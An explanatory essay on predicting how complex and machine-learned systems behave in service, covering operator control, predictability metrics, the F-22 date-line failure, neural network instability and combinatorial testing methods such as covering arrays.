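# Predicting how complex and learned systems will behave in service, and why trials cannot cover every condition

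## What it means to predict how a system will behave in service

A system in service is one that people rely on for real work, such as an autopilot on a passenger flight, a missile-defence battery on alert, or a language model that answers customers. Its developers test it first, and somebody then has to judge, from the tests and anything else they know, how it will behave in conditions the tests did not reproduce. Software engineers, military testers, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and evaluators of AI models all have to make this judgement, and each field has developed its own methods.

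The *operator* is the person who uses or supervises the system in service and is responsible for the tasks they give it. The *operational environment* is the real conditions of use, including weather, other people and machines, and any adversary. The *operating envelope* is the range of conditions in which the developer or buyer has stated the system is to be used; a small drone's envelope might exclude winds above a certain speed. A *learned system* gets some or all of its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules that people wrote. Developers usually build one with machine learning. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes machine learning as training a statistical model on data, normally in large volumes, so that it produces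 useful output from new data.

### The operator's problem

An operator who wants to use a system only where it behaves acceptably has to know where it does not. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, bases an account of control on this point. Paul Scharre was writing at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, about weapons that select their own targets, but his account starts with toasters, thermostats and cars. He argues that an operator who cannot watch and steer a system at every moment keeps effective control by accurately predicting how it will behave in the environment of use, including the conditions in which it will fail, and by correcting it when it stops doing what the operator intended. Scharre defines failure as any loss of this control, so a system can fail even when every part works.

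Correction takes time, and sometimes there is none. A householder who leaves a thermostat running finds out only on coming home whether it kept the temperature right. An attentive person in a slow self-driving car can brake before much goes wrong. Give the same wheel and brake to an inattentive passenger at highway speed in dense traffic and, Scharre argues, the control is an illusion. (How much damage a system can do before anyone stops it is a separate question, and a large part of deciding whether to use it at all.)

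People also need to predict a system's behaviour to correct it in time. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross that draws on a meeting of technical experts, explains that a supervisor can judge when to step in only by knowing what the system is about to do, which requires some knowledge of what is about to happen in its environment. Air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could switch them off. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a human driver kept in reserve for difficult conditions can make matters worse if the driver cannot tell early enough which conditions those are.

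A complex system may behave predictably and safely in most of the conditions it meets, and Scharre calls it a common misunderstanding to think that such systems are unpredictable in general. But nobody can confirm how the system will behave in every condition, and as it grows more complex, its operator becomes less sure where the failures begin. The operator can therefore see it behave well for a long time and still know almost nothing about its limits.

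### Predictability depends on who is predicting, and where

Predictability is how accurately a given person or method can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions. It therefore depends on the system, the environment and the predictor. The ICRC argues that predictability is not inherent in a robot's technical design, because a robot that functions predictably in one environment may stop doing so when that environment changes or when someone moves it to another. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) reports a similar finding from Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), that predictability has no universal scale because it changes with the operator's capacity to understand the system and with the surroundings.

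Zhou and colleagues illustrate the predictor's role with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six have the same average performance of 62.5%, so a buyer who saw only the averages would rank them equally. System A's performance depends on how winding the road is, so anyone who knows the route can forecast it with a simple curve. System B's performance depends on fog, and forecasting C and D requires both features. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern in either feature, so a person choosing a route has little basis for predicting them.

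An earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), puts the idea into a formula. In its simpler form, the unpredictability of a system is

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \,\right]$$

Here *i* is one case, such as a journey, *s* is the system and *u* is the user. *V* is the outcome that matters, such as safe arrival, and *v* is what happened. Each *p̂* is a predictor that gives probabilities for *V*, and *S* is the penalty for a bad forecast. *F<sub>b</sub>* is the set of predictors that a budget *b* of data, computing power or features allows. Unpredictability is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in that set achieves over the cases that come up.

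A common choice of penalty is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and result, with success as 1 and failure as 0. If a system succeeds at random seven times in ten, the best forecast is 0.7 every time, and its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. More data will not lower it. Statisticians call this irreducible part *aleatoric* uncertainty. The rest, *epistemic* uncertainty, comes from the predictor's limited information or skill, and a better predictor can reduce it. For example, System A looks erratic to a passenger who ignores the road but fairly regular to one who has looked at the map.

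But an average penalty can mislead an operator. To put numbers on the situation Scharre describes, suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses, always in the same rare combination of conditions. A predictor that forecasts success every time has an average penalty of 0.0001, which is close to perfect, but its forecasts don't show in which conditions the system will fail.

A region is more helpful than a score for deciding where to use a system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a *validity envelope* as the largest part of the range of cases in which expected performance stays at or above one chosen level while the forecasting penalty stays at or below another. For system A, this might be only the straighter roads. People set an operating envelope to state where operators may use a system, and ideally it lies inside the validity envelope. However, the performance and penalty in this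 definition are also averages, so a rare failure can still occur well inside the validity envelope.

### Reliability, determinism and understanding

Reliability is a measure of how often a system fails. The ICRC distinguishes it from predictability, which concerns what the system will do in a particular circumstance. A system may be predictable in its general functioning and still fail frequently. Zhou and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that sorts complaints into five departments and always picks a wrong one, so anyone can forecast with perfect accuracy whether its next answer will be correct. By the same reasoning, a program that picks departments at random is fairly predictable, since a person who always forecasts a wrong answer will be right four times in five. (The paper's table gives 0.20 for this program, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of predictability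 as accuracy in forecasting whether the answer is correct.) Neither program is useful, so Zhou and colleagues look for a trade-off between predictability and performance. But a car that always fails in thick fog and nowhere else is still quite usable if its owner can tell when there will be fog.

The anti-personnel landmine, the ICRC's main example, is the reverse case. It may detonate every time a certain weight presses on it, which makes it reliable, and also predictable in what the ICRC calls the narrow sense of knowing the process by which it works. But it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense of knowing the outcome, because the person who lays it does not know who or what will step on it, or when.

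*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect.

A deterministic system can still be hard to predict. It gives the same output whenever its starting state and inputs are the same, so in theory it is perfectly predictable, because some computable predictor would get every case right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that finding that predictor for an arbitrary system is intractable in practice. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighter jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. The failure shows no sign of chance, since the whole group failed at the same line. The date line was well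 known, but the testers had not identified its interaction with the software. Randomness, on the other hand, does not rule out useful prediction. The seven-in-ten system will fail in about 300 of its next thousand uses, even though nobody can say which ones.

Holland Michel writes that people widely regard both predictability and understandability as vital in AI systems. They want a system to do what they expect, and for reasons they can understand. Either can exist without the other. People can understand how the landmine works without being able to predict who its victims will be. A passenger who understands nothing about a self-driving car's software may still predict its performance well from the weather and the road, and Zhou and colleagues think trust in such a car would come from that ability to predict. They also distinguish prediction from explanation after the event. When a delivery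 robot fails to bring a parcel, they ask whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, and explaining the cause afterward does not answer that question.

Understanding how a system works helps to predict its behavior in new conditions. A forecast fitted to a car's past journeys holds for the kinds of weather on those journeys, but someone who knows that the car steers by lane markings can also guess how it will behave when snow covers them.

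### A thermostat, an autopilot and an image classifier

An old mechanical thermostat responds only to temperature and has one threshold, so its owner can work out what it will do at any temperature without testing it. The environment can still make the prediction wrong, for example if someone puts a lamp underneath the thermostat, but an owner who notices the lamp will recognize the problem.

An autopilot also follows rules that people wrote, but it has far more of them, and they interact. Scharre cites industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous internal testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA reduced the errors in its space shuttle code to zero, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and the process took teams of engineers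 a great deal of labour.

Accidents can result from operators misunderstanding a system as well as from errors in code. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, airspeed indicators froze in bad weather and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was still flying normally, but its pilots repeatedly misread what it was doing, put it into a stall and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre attributes their confusion partly to poor interfaces and opaque automation. Their *mental model*, the human-factors term for their working idea of how the aircraft behaved and when it would fail, no longer matched the aircraft. UNIDIR describes the general hazard that hidden interactions in a complex system can form feedback loops that operators cannot observe directly and may not know exist, because the loops lie outside their mental models.

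A trained image classifier has no list of rules that an operator can consult. It learns its behaviour from large sets of examples, and even its designers may not understand its internal structure. Scharre describes an experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune (2015) on networks that could generally identify objects about as well as people. When shown images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the networks labelled them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. No person would make these mistakes, so an operator cannot predict them by asking which pictures look difficult. Image classifiers have improved greatly since 2015, but an operator cannot tell from better average accuracy alone where the remaining errors are.

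People accept this partly because a more sophisticated system can cope with more kinds of situation before it reaches its limits. They also hand over a task partly so that they don't have to foresee every action. Scharre observes that a car for crowded city streets is hard to build precisely because nobody can say in advance when it must stop or turn. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people need to predict only whether the journey will end safely, not each action along the way. That works for a car with a known destination, but less well for the anti-radar weapons in the ICRC report, which circle over an area until they detect a certain kind of radar signal and then attack its source. The user may be confident that the weapon will find and hit a radar but not know which radar, or whether civilians are near it. What an operator has to predict therefore depends on where the harm could come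 from, and an overall forecast of success is enough only if success includes avoiding that harm.

### Four bases for a prediction

A prediction about how a system will behave in service can rest on trials, transparency, training or experience, and usually rests on a mixture of them. In trials, testers run the system in chosen conditions and record what it does. Transparency means features that let an operator see what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Training here means that operators practise with the system, including its failures, before they depend on it. Experience is what they later learn from using it in service. Both training and experience work by improving the operator's mental model. Trials have the advantage of producing results that a buyer or regulator can check. But Spazian and colleagues caution that testing cannot necessarily validate a complex system against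 every problem it might encounter in a complex environment. The most obvious reason is the number of possible conditions.

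## Why trials cannot cover every combination of conditions

Suppose a company builds a small drone that inspects bridges for cracks. Its testers write down 20 conditions that could affect it, such as wind speed, light, rain, battery charge, the colour of the concrete and the strength of the satellite signal. Each condition that can vary is a *factor*, and each value that the testers give it in a trial is a *level*. For wind they might choose five levels: 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 metres per second. If they choose five levels for every factor, the number of different trials is

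$$5^{20} = 95{,}367{,}431{,}640{,}625 \approx 9.5 \times 10^{13}$$

Testing every combination at one trial a second, day and night, would take about 3 million years. A million simulators running at once would finish in about three years, but adding two more factors would raise that to 75 years.

*Coverage* is the share of relevant conditions, or of combinations of them, that the trials have exercised. A programme of 10,000 flights would be large for a small drone, yet it would cover only about one combination in ten billion. Those flights could still include every level of every factor 2,000 times. A tester who measured coverage one factor at a time would therefore report 100%, and readers could easily conclude that little was left to test.

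### Why the true number is larger

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) is for teams that test military machines able to act without continuous human control. Its list of factors includes ten for weather, among them sun angle, humidity and visibility, and eight for terrain, such as vegetation, surface hardness and snow. It also includes background clutter (pedestrians, wildlife, radio traffic), anything an adversary might do, and friendly units in varying numbers and roles. The Department estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily run to billions or trillions of combinations. That estimate is modest, because the weather and terrain factors alone, at five levels each, give 5<sup>18</sup>, or 3.8 trillion, combinations.

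Many of the same factors affected older military vehicles, but those vehicles had a driver or pilot. The Department points out that a human operator observes the conditions and adjusts the system to suit them. Without an operator in continuous control, the system has to do this itself, and the trials have to check that it can.

Using five levels per factor is a simplification, because conditions such as wind speed vary continuously. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) describes the number of test cases for a self-driving car as explosive, because positions and speeds can take any value within a range. Values inside a computer are finite in number, but a single routine that takes two 32-bit numbers still has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which is roughly 190,000 times the number of combinations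 for the drone.

A list of levels also leaves out the order and timing of events. Within one minute the drone might lose its satellite signal, meet a gust and get a low-battery warning. Its software may cope with these events in one order and fail in another, or fail only when two occur within a few milliseconds of each other. Ten events can happen in 3,628,800 orders, even if their exact timing makes no difference.

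A system's behaviour can also depend on what it has stored, such as the map the drone has built over the past hour, so two trials with identical surroundings can still produce different responses to a wall. One kilobyte of memory can hold 2<sup>8,192</sup> different contents, a number with 2,467 digits. Most of those contents will never occur, but nobody can easily list the ones that will. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues call the growth in combinations of inputs, memory contents, mission contexts and possible actions "state-space explosion" in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit research body. They argue that testers cannot run even a representative sample of these combinations. To draw one, testers would need to know how often each combination will come up in service, and for a new system they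 generally don't.

Other vehicles and people add to the conditions a self-driving car can meet. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, describes these conditions as a large set of road layouts multiplied by the large set of positions and speeds that everything nearby could have in each layout. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, also cites a fleet of driverless taxis that blocked an intersection for hours. Each car was following its programmed logic correctly, but no single car could clear the jam. No number of trials with one car at a time would have produced this condition.

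An adversary can make untested conditions matter far more than their share of normal use suggests. If a car fails in one traffic situation in a million, ordinary driving may not produce that situation for years, but someone who has discovered it can set it up on the first day. Scharre lists several ways an enemy might cause such failures in war, including feeding a system false data and exploiting its predictable behavior. So a system that is easy for its operator to predict may also be easy for an enemy to predict.

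Sparrow and colleagues consider traditional testing effective for systems like anti-lock brakes, which decide whether to pump the brakes mainly by comparing one well-understood sensor reading with a threshold. Covering the combinations of conditions in trials becomes harder as designers add sensors and let the software control more of what the vehicle does.

### Why a pass does not carry over to nearby conditions

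A very large number of combinations would matter much less if testers could infer most results from a few tests. They can check a kitchen scale at a few weights, for example, instead of at every gram. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, because a smaller load of the same kind strains it less. Engineers can therefore build and test a structure for more stress than it will meet in service and be fairly confident about ordinary use. Some loads are exceptions, such as a wind that makes a bridge resonate, but engineers can calculate many of these from a structure's mass and stiffness.

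Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why software that survives a heavy load normally cannot be assumed safe at every lighter one. In a bridge, a small change in load produces a small change in strain. Digital systems generally lack this continuity, so testers cannot assume that similar inputs will give similar results. A bridge usually fails because of too much of some identifiable stress, whereas software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events. Testers can still overload a program to find bugs.

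The following lines could be part of the inspection drone's software. They are meant to stop the drone if it comes within a metre of a wall or if its distance sensor gives no reading.

```python
def keep_flying(distance_cm):
    if distance_cm == 500:      # sensor's code for "no reading"
        return False
    return distance_cm > 100
```

The maker of a drone's distance sensor has used the number 500 to mean "no reading". The drone keeps flying at 499 cm or 501 cm from a wall, but at exactly 500 cm it stops in mid-air because it treats the distance as a missing reading.

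Careful testing could easily miss this. Suppose the testers try the function at 50 cm, at 300 cm and with the sensor unplugged. All three results are correct, and together the trials run every line of the program, so the *code coverage*, the proportion of the program that the tests have run, is 100%. The Department of Defense distinguishes code coverage from coverage of conditions and warns that code coverage does not necessarily show whether testing of the whole system is adequate.

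Real faults can be just as hard to trigger. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A self-driving system can also pass and fail over alternating ranges of a single condition. Li and colleagues ran simulated lane-change trials on Apollo, an open-source autopilot. The table shows results at one fixed speed, with the car ahead in the new lane 55 simulator units away. Only the distance of the car approaching from behind changes.

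| Distance of arriving car | What Apollo did |
|---|---|
| 40 to 55 | Waited safely |
| 60 to 80 | Software failure |
| 85 to 150 | Waited safely |
| 155 to 180 | Software failure |
| 185 to 320 | Stopped partway and blocked the arriving car |

A tester who tried distances of 50, 100 and 150 would have seen three passes. The second failing band is especially narrow at its edge, where the arriving car was at 155 and Apollo failed only when the car ahead was at 55, but waited safely when that car was at 50 or 60.

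These results also cast doubt on the common shortcut of testing only the worst cases, because more distance ought to make a lane change easier. Li and colleagues chose their trials on the assumption that a well-designed autopilot that handles the most critical case will handle less critical ones. Sifakis now cites the same experiments as evidence that AI driving systems do not behave this way. He concludes that a car may get through a complex intersection and still fail in a simpler scenario.

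Trained networks have similar breaks. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted photographs by one pixel, as if someone had turned the camera very slightly. For about 40% of test images, some one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation in leading networks. Shifman and Weiss judged this by checking whether the network still picked out the same image as the closest match. The final label was more stable. For a network called DINOv2, a random one-pixel shift changed the label about 2.4% of the time, while the worst one-pixel shift changed it for about 6.5% of images. The difference gives some idea of what an adversary gains by choosing the case, even when the only choice is the direction of the shift.

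Newer models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that shifting an image by a few pixels or harmlessly rewording a question often changed the answers of then-leading systems. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), small shifts or crops could flip the answer for about 16 to 17% of images. Over a third of images flipped under at least one of the study's changes, which also included rotation and added text. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) reports that even a slight change in exposure can flip the final answers of frontier models. In one example, a model wrote identical text for two versions of a picture until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and it then predicted different actions.

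Developers can reduce a sensitivity once they know about it. Shifman and Weiss found a way to choose which part of each image to analyse that cut the share of images vulnerable to a one-pixel shift to under 5%, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Operators can also make some use of the instability, because Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers which stayed the same under small changes were much more likely to be correct. But a remedy for shifted images does not necessarily help with changes in exposure, and developers have to think of testing exposure before they can address it.

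### Conditions that nobody listed

The counts so far include only factors that somebody has written down. Testers may leave out a factor they know about. The drone's testers, for example, may know that sea spray clouds the lens but be unable to afford trials on the coast. They can record this gap, and the buyer can exclude coastal bridges from the operating envelope. Neither can do that for a factor that nobody thought of. It stays at whatever value it happened to have where the trials took place, and it can cause a failure even when measured coverage is complete.

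The F-22 fighter illustrates both kinds of gap. Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007) reports that the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command warned that heavy jamming of roadside bombs could blind some of an aircraft's surveillance sensors. The F-22 had not flown trials in similar conditions, so that gap was known. The F-22's failure on the way to Japan in February 2007 came from an interaction that, according to Scharre, testing had not identified.

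Accounts of that failure differ. In Scharre's, all the computers on eight aircraft shut down. Johnson (2007), in the official Air Force news release *Raptors arrive at Kadena*, mentions only a software issue that affected navigation and made the aircraft return to Hawaii. Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch*, which quotes an Air Combat Command spokesman, reports that twelve jets were on their way, that navigation malfunctioned on six, and that all twelve turned back. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) adds that the fault hindered communications, that several pilots tried and failed to restart the system, and that tanker aircraft helped them get back.

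The claim that every system failed seems to come from Don Shepperd, a retired general who discussed the incident on CNN two weeks later, in a broadcast that Scharre cites. According to a transcript in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*, Shepperd said "all systems" but then listed navigation, the fuel systems and only part of the communications. The Air Force's version is the better evidence, but it does not show whether crossing the date line was enough to cause the fault. If six of the twelve aircraft failed, the others may not have reached the line yet, or the fault may also have required some other condition.

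The cause is also uncertain. When FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the Air Force declined to discuss specific systems or locations. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests that the trouble came from longitude rather than the change of date. An aircraft flying west from Hawaii passes from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east, a movement of only a hundredth of a degree. Many programs store west as negative, so simple subtraction would give a jump of 359.99 degrees. The Air Force has not confirmed this explanation, but it would be a good example of software failing at a point where there is no physical discontinuity.

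The aircraft had already flown in many places. The squadron was based in Virginia and had recently deployed to Alaska, and Government Executive mentions extensive trials at Edwards and Nellis air force bases, in California and Nevada. All of these places have west longitudes. On the way from Virginia to Hawaii, the jets' longitude changed by about 80 degrees without reaching 180 degrees, where west longitude becomes east. A plot of those flights by longitude would have appeared to show good coverage.

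Testing more aircraft would not have helped much either. The Air Force applied the correction to all 87 of its F-22s, since it had no reason to think the others were free of the fault. Sparrow and colleagues likewise argue that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time.

The testers could have thought of the date line, since it is on every map, and a checklist of past failures would now include it. Such lists reduce the number of surprises, but nobody can show that a list is complete. Thomas Christie, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that with software as complex as the F-22's it is "almost impossible to thoroughly test everything".

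### Why a learned component makes this harder

A programmer who reads the drone's distance function can see the number 500 and check what happens there. The drone's crack detector is a trained network, and reading its code would not show which conditions to check. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that should stop at stop signs but has learned to stop for a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. The vehicle would pass every trial with ordinary stop signs but fail when it met another object of the same red. A tester who assumed that it recognized the shape would have little reason to try such an object.

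A learned component usually has no full specification either. The rule for stopping near a wall fits in one sentence, and a tester can use it to work out the correct result at any distance. No one can write a comparable rule for telling a crack from a stain or a shadow by its pixels, which is largely why developers train a network to do it. Testers can therefore check the detector only on photographs that people have collected and labeled. They also have no written thresholds to test above and below.

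There is also normally no physical model for predicting behaviour in untested conditions. An engineer who has measured the drag on a wing at several speeds can use aerodynamics to calculate it at others, and to say roughly where the calculation stops being valid. No equation links the angle of the sun to the chance that a network will miss a crack. The Department notes that learned components may have no underlying physics model that consistently predicts their outputs, and that testers therefore need comprehensive trials of the whole system. There are too many combinations of conditions to run such trials.

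Testers of conventional software can aim to run every line or every branch, and they can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has a required property. Sifakis argues that AI systems have no equivalent coverage criteria, and that testing can show defects in a neural network but never prove their absence. The Department adds that large conventional programs can also be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively. Shepperd attributed the F-22's failure to an error in a couple of lines of code, and the Honolulu Advertiser reported that engineers found the fault within hours and corrected it within days. By contrast, a developer whose crack detector misses cracks in low winter sun may have no faulty lines of code to correct. Retraining it with more winter photographs may help, but can also change the detector's behaviour in conditions that it had already passed.

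## How to choose a limited set of trials

Most software failures that engineers have traced depend on very few factors, so the huge number of combinations does not rule out adequate testing. Suppose the inspection drone's software crashes whenever rain coincides with a low battery. The other 18 conditions, such as the colour of the concrete, make no difference, so any flight in rain with a low battery will expose the fault. The testers can then skip nearly all of the 95 trillion combinations, provided that their trials include every small group of conditions that could cause a failure.

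### Grouping inputs and testing at the edges

Testers usually start by dividing the values of each factor into *equivalence classes*, groups within which they expect the system to behave alike. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) gives the example of a car's braking system, with speeds grouped as 0 to 5, 5 to 30, 30 to 80 and 80 to 200 km/h. If the grouping is right, tests at 35 and 72 km/h will either both pass or both fail, and four speeds, one from each group, are enough. Testers call this assumption the *uniformity hypothesis*. The drone's five wind speeds depend on it too, since a trial at 6 metres per second has to represent all speeds from about 4.5 to 7.5.

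Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a class, for example by writing "greater than" where they meant "at least". In boundary testing, testers therefore try the values on and just beside each edge. For a drone that must stop within a metre of a wall, they would try 99, 100 and 101 cm. These tests would miss the fault at 500 cm unless a tester knew from the sensor's manual that 500 was a special value.

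Boundary tests take little effort, and a single extreme value has triggered some expensive failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded that of its predecessor, Ariane 4. They also cite the warship USS Yorktown, which was disabled when a zero in one database field made a program divide by zero.

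### Combinatorial testing

Testers then have to decide which levels to try together. Take three conditions that are either present or absent. Trying every combination would need eight flights, but these four include every pair:

| Flight | Rain | Darkness | Low battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values, so a fault that needs only two of the conditions will appear in at least one flight, but one that needs rain, darkness and a low battery together will not. Testers call this method *pairwise testing*. A *covering array* is a table of trials that includes every combination of values for every group of *t* conditions, where *t* is the array's strength. The saving increases with the number of conditions. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei,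 2010) gives an array of 13 trials that includes every combination of values for any three of ten on-off conditions, which have 1,024 full combinations.

The drone has 20 factors with five levels each. The numbers of pairs and triples of levels are

$$\binom{20}{2} \times 5^2 = 190 \times 25 = 4{,}750$$

$$\binom{20}{3} \times 5^3 = 1{,}140 \times 125 = 142{,}500$$

Each flight sets all 20 factors, so it tests 190 pairs and 1,140 triples of settings. Dividing the total number of combinations by the number tested per flight gives a minimum of 25 flights for all pairs and 125 for all triples. The minimum rises to 625 for groups of four, 3,125 for five and 15,625 for six.

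Real arrays are larger than the minimum, because some flights have to repeat pairs that earlier ones included. For 20 inputs with ten values each, the minimum for pairs is 100 trials, and one program produced an array of 180. Kuhn and colleagues give the size of an array of strength *t* as roughly proportional to *v<sup>t</sup>* log *n*, for *n* factors with *v* levels each. Doubling the drone's factors to 40 would therefore add only about a quarter to the number of flights, but raising the strength by one would multiply it by about five.

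If testers choose the levels at random for a programme of 10,000 flights, any given combination of three levels will occur about 80 times, but any given combination of six has only about an even chance of occurring at all.

### How many conditions real failures needed

How large the groups need to be is an empirical question. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to investigate it in 1999, it found no earlier study. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from the development of a large scientific data system at NASA and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. They compared the results with counts for recalled medical devices and for early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 NIST guide adds counts for network security software and for TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance program in which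 researchers had planted the errors. For each number of conditions, the table gives the percentage of failures that could be triggered by that many or fewer.

| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
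| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six conditions. Pairwise testing, the most common form, could have missed from 3% of the failures in the medical devices to 47% of those in TCAS. In the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, it found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of those in the engine and interface.

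These are strong results for conventional software, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed and explained. Of 342 medical device recalls, only 109 had enough information to count the conditions involved, and the other 233 may well include the harder cases. A fault that needs ten conditions might not have caused a failure yet, or a user might have dismissed the failure as a random crash. Some counts may also be too high, because the researchers included every doubtful condition in the browser and server reports, so some failures recorded as needing six conditions may need fewer.

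Failures may also take more conditions to trigger as a product matures. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that this happens because testing and use remove the simple faults first. The network security products fit this explanation, since they were already in use and single conditions caused only 17% of their failures. But the medical devices were also in use, and single conditions caused 66% of their failures. A team therefore can't use the table to find the right strength for a new kind of product. The 2004 paper recommends groups of four to six, according to how dependable the software must be, and advises developers to collect failure histories for each type of application. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes such testing as "effectively exhaustive" but adds that it cannot guarantee finding every defect.

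Combinatorial testing assumes that the list of factors is complete, that each level fairly represents its class, and that somebody can recognise a wrong result. It may also work less well where the order of events matters. NIST has a tool that generates trials with events in different orders, but testers of an AI agent would have to cover the whole sequences of steps, or trajectories, that it takes in its tasks.

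### Whether the rule holds for learned systems

NIST recommends the same method for self-driving vehicles. Its *Autonomous Systems* attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. An array of strength four would have included that combination, but only if somebody had listed all four as factors. A study that NIST summarises gives the method some experimental support. Klück and colleagues (2023) compared ways of testing automated driving functions, and arrays of strength three exposed every type of fault in their list. Random testing and automated search did not do so in every experiment.

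However, the fault counts include no trained networks, and the likely reason for the low numbers does not apply to them. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures involve few variables because few decisions in a program depend on many. In 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software, 74% tested a single variable and 98% tested three or fewer. A trained network does not reach its answer through such branches. Every pixel in an image can affect the output, so nothing in the network's structure limits a failure to six conditions.

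Equivalence classes are also less reliable. A tester might group all photographs of wet concrete at dusk, but the network may find the crack in one and miss it in another because their pixels differ. Suppose it misses 3% of cracks in these conditions and each flight photographs one crack. An array of 50 flights would include the pair "wet" and "dusk" about twice, so the chance of seeing at least one miss in those conditions would be about 6%. In ordinary software, a fault that depends only on those two conditions would appear on every flight that combined them.

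This also makes failures harder to diagnose. Testers of a conventional program can list the combinations that occurred in a failed trial and cross out those that also occurred in a successful one. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, limit this reasoning to deterministic systems. A trained network may give the same answer every time it receives exactly the same image, but that doesn't help much, because the testers have listed only conditions such as light and rain, which do not determine the image.

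### Measuring what the trials have covered

For critical aviation software, testers must show that every condition in every decision can independently change the outcome. NIST notes that this standard is hard or impossible to apply to neural networks, because their behaviour depends on learned connections. Since 2017 researchers have tried *neuron coverage* as a substitute. In its simplest form, it is the share of a network's units whose output passes some threshold in at least one test.

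Neuron coverage has not proved very good at finding errors. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried several versions on language models and found that inputs that caused errors raised coverage only 0.32% more than harmless noisy inputs did. Coverage generally rose with the variety of the inputs, so it can help identify a repetitive set of tests. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that one leading measure, NLC, does not qualify as a coverage criterion. Its values have no upper limit, so no score would mean complete coverage.

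NIST measures coverage of the inputs instead, using a program that counts the combinations of levels in a record of past trials. The program doesn't need access to the code. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei applied it to 7,489 tests that engineers had written for a spacecraft with 82 variables. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests included every possible pair of values. At the train maker Bombardier Transportation, engineers' hand-written tests covered on average 78.6% of pairs of values, 57% of triples and 13% of groups of six.

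A buyer needs to ask what a coverage percentage measures, because the same tests can produce different figures. In one of NIST's examples, four tests of four on-off variables include 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. But they include all four combinations of values for only two of the six pairs of variables, or 33%.

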